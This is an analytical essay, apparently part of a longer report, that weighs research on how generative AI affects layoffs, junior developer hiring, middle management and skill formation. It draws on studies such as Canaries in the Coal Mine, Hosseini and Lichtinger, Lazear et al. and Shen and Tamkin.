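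AI can also lead to layoffs without doing anyone's work. A company that spends billions on chips and data centres may cut staff to pay for them, which seems to be what Amazon's chief financial officer described. In that case AI is a cause of the job losses, but somebody else still has to do the coordination work.

The research firm Gartner tried to separate these causes in a study of nearly 1.4 million jobs, summarised in CFO Brew's *AI layoffs more about ‘repositioning’ than ‘replacement’*. AI played some part in 21% of layoffs in the first half of 2025 and 13% in the second. In most of these cases, companies were cutting older businesses to put more resources into AI. Layoffs directly caused by AI making staff more productive were about 1% of the total, and in the second half of the year most of those were at two companies.

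Those figures are hard to reconcile with Gartner's (2024) forecast that through 2026, 20% of organisations would use AI to flatten their structure, "eliminating more than half of current middle management positions". If those organisations were of typical size, at least 10% of all middle-management jobs would disappear. The rise Gallup found in the average span implies a fall of about that size, but the distribution of team sizes doesn't fit the forecast. Halving the number of managers in a typical company would turn teams of six into teams of twelve, whereas much of the growth Gallup found was in teams of 25 or more, and the median didn't change.

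These studies didn't measure how many companies had removed more than half their middle managers, so they can't refute the forecast outright. But with less than a month of the forecast period left, the evidence is strongly against it. Gartner's layoff study ends in 2025, and companies have made large cuts since then. Another Gartner survey (Gartner, 2026) found that about 80% of organisations piloting or using "autonomous business" technology had reduced their workforce. But those organisations are not typical, and the figure doesn't show how many jobs they cut or whether those were management jobs. Organisations with good returns on the technology had cut staff about as often as those with poor returns, which would be surprising if the cuts reflected how well the technology worked.

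Layoff data also miss people a company never hires. This matters most for junior staff, who are the subject of economists' most careful comparisons between jobs and companies with more and less AI.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They ranked occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, then divided them into five groups. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their main figure compares the two:

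shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%

Employment of young people in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in less exposed jobs. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed occupations, so the data show no general collapse in jobs.

Earlier versions of the paper reported declines of 13% and 16%, but those figures adjusted for changes affecting whole firms, so they can't be compared directly with the later ones. By the simpler measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026. The shortfall reflects slower hiring rather than more departures, since young people in exposed jobs became less likely to leave. The estimate hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude computer occupations, so it isn't just a result of trouble in the software industry.

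The type of AI use seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Claude to distinguish occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them from those where they mostly work through tasks with it. Employment of the youngest workers had fallen by about 10% more where automation was one standard deviation more common, while employment of people in their forties had grown by about 2% more where joint work was one standard deviation more common.

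Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides their exposure to AI. The table below shows what happens to the estimate when the researchers adjust for some of those differences. It compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, at firms with records going back to 2018.

| Adjustment | Change in employment at ages 22–25, relative to least exposed jobs | Standard error |
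|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | 5.7 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the estimate, though the researchers warn that their measure comes from earlier rate changes, which mainly affected goods-producing industries. Adjusting for education halves the estimate. Graduates may have faced problems unrelated to AI, such as disrupted studies during the pandemic. But education may also be part of how AI affects jobs, because language models are good at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach. If so, adjusting for education removes some of AI's effect from the estimate. With all three adjustments, the estimate is no longer statistically significant.

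The gap is also much smaller in a large national government survey than in the ADP data. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI fell behind the least exposed fifth by 2.2 points in the survey, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. The interval around the survey figure includes zero. A summary of the new version, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), attributes the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration.

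A third difficulty is that jobs exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was likely anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that young workers' relative position in these jobs had returned to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022 and then kept falling for more than three years. The later fall is therefore unlikely to be just a return to normal, but that doesn't establish that AI caused it. The researchers call their results descriptive rather than causal.

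### Remote work as a rival explanation

Remote work could also explain why companies hire fewer juniors. A new developer at home can't ask the person at the next desk how refunds work, and it is harder for her manager to notice when she is stuck. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that these problems make experienced staff more attractive to employers. The jobs that people can do from home are largely the same jobs that AI can affect. When occupations are ranked on each measure, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77. A study that measures only remote work or only AI may therefore pick up the effect of the other.

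Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they analysed AI exposure and remote work separately, each predicted a fall of around five percentage points in juniors' share of new hires by 2025 for a difference in exposure of two standard deviations. When they analysed the two together, the remote work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero.

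Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this analysis as closely as they could with the ADP data and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in juniors' share of hiring. They conclude that the results differ because the studies used different data. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job adverts and defined juniors partly by position, whereas the ADP analysis used payroll records and age. Neither study shows conclusively whether AI caused the decline, but together they make it hard to attribute all of it to AI.

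If remote work is part of the cause, managers affect junior hiring separately from AI exposure. Juniors are more expensive to employ when supervision is scarce, and removing managers makes it scarcer. Cutting management layers could therefore reduce junior hiring even at a company that uses no AI.

### Junior jobs at companies that adopt AI

Comparing companies avoids some of the problems of comparing occupations. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used LinkedIn profiles and job adverts to follow more than 280,000 American firms from 2015 to 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone to build generative AI into its work or run it there. They used a language model to exclude adverts that merely mentioned AI. They found 10,433 adopters by March 2025. These were under 4% of the firms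 but employed about 16% of the workers.

Junior employment had followed the same trend at adopters and other firms until the end of 2022. It then fell at adopters by about 9% relative to the others within six quarters. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so. A stricter version of the comparison looks at juniors and seniors in the same firm:

effect = (junior growth − senior growth at adopters) − (junior growth − senior growth at other firms)

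Suppose, with invented figures, that junior jobs fall by 4% and senior jobs grow by 6% at firms that adopted AI, while junior jobs grow by 3% and senior jobs by 4% at other firms. Junior job growth is then 10 percentage points below senior job growth at adopters and 1 point below it at other firms, so the estimated effect is a fall of 9 points. A bad year that hits everyone at a firm equally cancels out. With the real data, this version also gave a fall of about 9%, and the May 2026 revision of the paper keeps that result.

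The drop in junior jobs came mainly from slower hiring, as in the payroll data. Juniors at adopting firms became less likely to leave and slightly more likely to be promoted. Tasks that AI can do also became less common in these firms' junior job adverts, with no similar change in senior adverts.

The comparison within firms would not remove the influence of factors that affect juniors more than seniors, and remote work may be one of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that firms with more remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger adjust for changes that affected juniors across an industry, but remote work also varies between firms in the same industry. Some firms that never advertised for an integrator also used AI, which would tend to make the estimated effect too small.

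The decline also began early, in the first months of 2023, when ChatGPT was new and few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. By late 2025, some firms had acted on such expectations. Gartner (2026) reports that in a survey of 110 heads of human resources, 22% said at least one leader in their organisation had stopped hiring for entry-level roles because of AI. If firms expected too much of AI, they may later hire juniors again.

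Junior jobs can fall even if newer developers gain more from AI, as some studies find. A company that wants no more software than before needs fewer juniors if each of them produces more. Hosseini and Lichtinger also theorize that AI may do some junior tasks entirely, which would reduce the need for juniors too. AI could also let juniors take over work that used to require a senior colleague, which would increase the need for juniors, but the researchers found little sign of this shift in job adverts.

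Junior jobs are changing in content as well as number. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) examined whether job adverts had changed because employers wanted different occupations or because the same occupations now involved different tasks. It found both changes in junior jobs, often at the same time. A count of junior adverts would miss a company that hires as many juniors as before but now asks them to check code written by an AI agent.

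### Why junior hiring, management and senior pay can move separately

These findings don't necessarily form a single trend, because AI could replace junior staff, make managers unnecessary or enrich experienced staff without doing the other two.

Suppose the invoicing company has a manager, two senior developers and six juniors. Three juniors leave, and the company uses agents instead of replacing them. The manager now supervises five people instead of eight, but the team still needs a manager, so only junior hiring has fallen. A second company still replaces juniors who leave, but it puts two teams under one manager because AI now writes the weekly progress reports. Neither company needs to pay its senior developers more unless a competitor tries to hire them.

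The outcomes can also affect one another. If the first company loses enough juniors, it may merge their team with another and need fewer managers after all. If companies follow Meta in turning managers into individual contributors, more people with experience will compete for senior technical jobs, which could hold down pay even as demand for experience grows.

The pay data so far show no clear reward for experience. In the ADP data, base salaries adjusted for inflation followed similar paths across age groups and levels of AI exposure. Among new hires in exposed jobs, starting pay rose slightly faster for older people. Among people who stayed with the same employer, pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs, and not only for the young. The data exclude bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of a senior developer's income, so they may miss some of the reward. Employers may also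 adjust salaries more slowly than hiring.

The evidence on senior jobs doesn't settle what is happening to managers, either. Senior employment kept growing at the firms Hosseini and Lichtinger classed as adopters, but senior employees include managers and experienced specialists. A firm could replace ten managers with ten senior engineers without changing its number of senior employees. The age groups in the payroll data have the same limitation, because a 45-year-old may run a department or manage nobody.

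In the long run, weak junior hiring could make experienced staff scarce and raise their pay. Today's senior developers learned much of their judgement in junior jobs. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) argues that if AI limits juniors' access to the best firms and mentors, it can reduce the future supply of the expertise it makes more useful. A company that hires juniors pays to train them, but a competitor can hire them once they are good. Each company may therefore save money by training fewer people, even if all companies later struggle to find people who can judge an agent's work.

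## What managers contribute beyond coordination

Suppose the manager at the invoicing company talks a customer out of a feature that would have taken two developers two months. She also persuades a senior developer to turn down a job elsewhere, and she moves a junior who struggles with databases to the team that designs screens, where he does well. None of this adds a commit to her GitHub record. GitHub lists the senior and junior developers' later work under their own names, and it doesn't record the work saved by dropping the feature.

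Economists therefore study managers by looking at the people around them, for example by comparing a worker's output under different managers or tracking who leaves. In software, the value of an engineer's code seems "inherently difficult to quantify", as Hoffman and Tadelis (2018) write in *People Management Skills, Employee Attrition, and Manager Rewards*. The best measurements of output come from simpler work.

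### Output under different bosses

*The Value of Bosses* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2012) followed 23,878 workers and 1,940 bosses at a large service company from 2006 to 2010. The workers handled about ten customer transactions an hour, and a computer timed each one. Most workers changed boss several times a year, so the researchers could compare the same person's output under different bosses.

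Replacing a boss at the 10th percentile of quality with one at the 90th raised a nine-person team's output by about 12 transactions an hour, slightly more than a tenth worker would have added. The company didn't seem to give the good bosses better workers. New hires filled whichever vacancy came up, and bosses who got more out of experienced staff also got more out of the new hires.

This job required very little coordination. Team members worked separately, and their bosses mostly taught and motivated them, without hiring people or assigning tasks. The gap between good and bad bosses must therefore come mainly from something else. An early draft concluded that teaching was the biggest part, as Slate (2012) reported, but the 2013 revision says there is no evidence on the cause. About 35% of a boss's effect remained six months later and 26% after a year. This fading fits motivation better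 than teaching, although new products and procedures may also have made old lessons less useful.

The study is less reliable on what an average boss is worth, because no team worked without one. Lazear and colleagues estimate that the average boss adds 18 transactions an hour, or 1.75 times an average worker's output. To get this figure, they assume that a boss at the 10th percentile is worth as much as a worker at the 90th.

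Their model also gives a rough idea of what happens when spans of control widen:

effect on each worker = boss's quality ÷ (team size)^0.3

The exponent would be 0 if teaching worked like a lecture, where team size doesn't matter, and 1 if it worked like private tutoring. With an exponent of 0.3, doubling a team from nine workers to 18 reduces the boss's effect on each worker by 19%. Two average bosses with nine workers each together add 36 transactions an hour, while one average boss with all 18 workers adds about 29. With one boss instead of two, the company loses about two-thirds of one worker's output but saves a boss's salary, which is 1.5 to 2 times a worker's.

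On these figures, wider spans pay for themselves, but the exponent comes from ordinary differences in team size. Teaching a developer may be closer to tutoring, because the lesson depends on the code she is working on. With an exponent of 1, the merged team would lose 18 transactions an hour, about what the second boss costs.

### Who stays

Hoffman and Tadelis studied a large technology firm over about two and a half years between 2011 and 2015. Engineers made up 36% of their data, and most of the rest came from fields such as marketing, finance and sales. Employees confidentially rated their managers on six statements, including whether the manager coached them and whether they trusted the manager.

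Moving from a manager at the 10th percentile of these ratings to one at the 90th predicted 60% lower staff turnover. The relationship was also strong among the high performers whom the firm most wanted to keep.

The ratings were noisy. A manager who scored ten points above another in one year scored only about four points higher on average in the next. Hoffman and Tadelis therefore used each manager's score in one survey to predict the score in the other, which removes errors that affect only one year. Without this correction, the estimated effect on turnover is roughly half as large.

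A team might also rate its manager highly, and stay, because its project is going well. To rule this out, the researchers looked at people who joined the firm after their manager's rating, at people who changed managers, and at managers who moved to another site or function. All three comparisons supported the main result. Lazear and colleagues found a similar but smaller pattern at the service company, where turnover was 12% lower under a boss one standard deviation above average.

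However, better-rated managers at the technology firm did not consistently improve their staff's performance ratings, pay growth or chances of promotion. The strongest evidence from a firm that employs many engineers is therefore about retention rather than productivity. Keeping a developer who knows the payment system may be very valuable, but a study that counts commits for six months could easily miss that value.

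### Who does which job

Managers can also raise output by moving people to work that suits them. Minni's *Making the Invisible Hand Visible* used records of 200,000 office workers and 30,000 managers at a multinational. According to Chicago Booth, the company was a European consumer products business, not a software firm, and the data cover 2011 to 2021. Minni classed managers as good if they had been promoted quickly, then used the company's practice of rotating managers between teams to see how workers fared under a good one.

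These workers were more likely to change jobs within the company, sideways as well as upwards. Seven years after the new manager arrived, they earned 30% more and performed better on objective measures, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The value of good management, and also talent allocation* (2025). The gains lasted after the manager had left, whereas most of the boss effect at the service company faded within months. One possible reason is that workers can stay in the jobs a manager found for them even after they forget the manager's encouragement.

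Managers on the fast track may also have more influence over who gets promoted, which could account for some of the extra pay, though the better performance suggests that influence isn't the whole explanation. Minni also projects that doubling the share of good managers would raise output per worker by 61%. A software company with 60 staff would probably gain less because it has far fewer jobs to move people between.

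The measurement closest to software development comes from video games. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School found that middle managers had about three times as much influence on a game's results as individual designers or software engineers, according to Klement on Investing's *In praise of the (good) middle manager*. If managers account for much of the difference between successful and unsuccessful games, some of them are making games worse. Game managers also do a lot of coordination, and the finding doesn't separate the effect of that from the effect of their other work.

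### Industries with more managers

*The Manager Mass Exodus* (Terrazas, 2025) reports that American industries with a larger share of managers tend to have higher output per hour. The data on managers come from 8,500 small and medium-sized businesses that use the payroll company Gusto. Managers made up about 3% of staff in accommodation and food service, where output was $67 an hour, and 13% in utilities, where it was $590.

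The comparison is weak evidence of how managers affect productivity. An hour's work at a power company produces a lot because the company owns power stations, and it would still produce a lot with half as many managers. Property companies, where 9% of workers are managers and output is $576 an hour, likewise earn much of their income from buildings. Productive industries may also be able to afford more managers. Terrazas suggests that smaller teams leave more time for mentoring, but says the reason for the pattern is "unclear". A better test would follow similar companies in one industry as some removed managers.

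### Learning with AI help

Of the things managers do beyond coordination, training is the one AI experiments have tested most directly. Code output is a poor measure of training, because a junior developer's invoice export looks the same on GitHub whether or not she could have written it herself. Fan (2026) likewise argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that records of AI use in general show what people produce with help, and that researchers have to take the help away to find out what someone has learned.

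Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The participants had up to 35 minutes to write two small pieces of code with it. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that they averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others (p = 0.01), but the gap in the paper is 4.15 marks out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the task and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them how.

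More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, so they were novices only in Trio. Participants without AI scored higher at every level of experience. The result therefore applies to experienced developers learning an unfamiliar system as well as to new graduates.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

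| Way of using AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
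| Relied on AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked better questions may already have been stronger programmers. Most of those who learned well with AI did no better than the average person without it. The trial tested a chatbot, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more because they require less thought from the user.

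If the way people use AI does cause the difference, mentoring becomes more valuable. A mentor who persuaded a junior developer to ask the AI about concepts instead of handing it the whole task could protect most of her learning, and this would add two or three minutes to a task like this one. She may not choose to work this way herself, since the students in the experiment by Balepur and colleagues preferred the coding agent even though they reported understanding their code less well. Banning AI may not work either, because 25% to 35% of the people told to work without it in two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies used it anyway.

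The trial had no human helpers, though, so it can't show that a mentor would have done better than the chatbot. A senior colleague who fixes every error for a junior might teach her just as little.

### Who does the teaching

Juniors may already be getting less teaching from the people around them. In the survey by Mali and colleagues, developers reported talking through problems with peers less often when they programmed with AI, and receiving somewhat less feedback on their code. Managers would find it harder to fill the gap if each had more people to supervise. Fortune (2026) reports that in a Gartner survey, 75% of heads of human resources said managers were already overwhelmed by their growing responsibilities. An economist at Gusto told Axios that junior employees especially need training and mentorship from a manager they know well (*Middle managers fade as AI rises*, 2025).

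Critics of management can reply that many managers weren't providing much of this anyway. If bosses differ as much as Lazear and colleagues found, a company could lose its weakest ones with little harm. Gallup's research on more than 92,000 teams suggests that team size alone doesn't predict performance, according to Allwork.Space (2026). This evidence supports removing bad managers, not whole layers, because a company that abolishes a level of management also loses the good managers on it, unless it finds them other jobs.

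Senior developers can also teach without managing anyone, for example in code review. The bosses in the service company were somewhat like the "player-coaches" in Jack Dorsey's plan for Block, since they taught and motivated people but mostly left hiring and task assignment to others. Their results suggest that a company can separate teaching from much of the rest of management. Someone still has to protect time for teaching. A senior developer who spends an afternoon explaining the refund system gets less of her own work done, and a company that ranks developers by pull requests will discourage her from doing it again.

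AI may also be able to do some of the coaching. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some of them with AI. Those with access scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test without AI, and the gain was still there a week later. It came mainly from students who had asked for explanations. Fan also describes a trial with 968 people in which AI commented on their attempts at empathic conversation, a skill many people would expect to learn from a human. Their skill improved by nearly one standard deviation.

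The tool's design makes a large difference. In another trial that Fan reviews, high-school students with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice scores even more and did not detectably lower exam scores. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the value of AI tutoring in mathematics depended on how the exercises were organised around it.

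None of these coaching trials took place in a software company, where a junior might need to learn why a team abandoned its first payment system. Still, the trials weaken the claim that juniors need a manager to teach them. A company could set its coding assistant to give hints during a junior's first months, and one senior developer could choose those settings for everyone. Mentors could then focus on teaching what the assistant doesn't know and noticing when a junior has stopped learning.

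### What the developer studies leave out

Studies of developers are most informative about the parts of management that leave records in software or email, such as assigning issues, reviewing code and answering routine questions. They are also relevant to setting tasks and checking results, which people also do with AI agents. Weidmann and colleagues' puzzle experiment covers drawing information out of a team. The learning trials cover a small part of training, over minutes or hours.

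Studies of AI coding tools provide almost no evidence on how managers affect retention, motivation and job moves. Studies that follow individual developers usually treat the team, the manager and the job as fixed and measure how much more each person produces with a tool, so they can't show that a particular developer would have been best used in a different job. They also don't measure good decisions not to build something. If a manager cancels a useless project, her team's commits may fall, while a team that uses agents to finish a similar project will appear to have become more productive.

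To find out whether AI makes these functions less necessary, a company would have to vary managers as well as tools. It could give every team the same agents, widen the span of control for some randomly chosen teams, and track who leaves, who changes jobs and what juniors can do without AI. A few months would be enough to measure pull requests, but the pay gains Minni measured came seven years after the change of manager.
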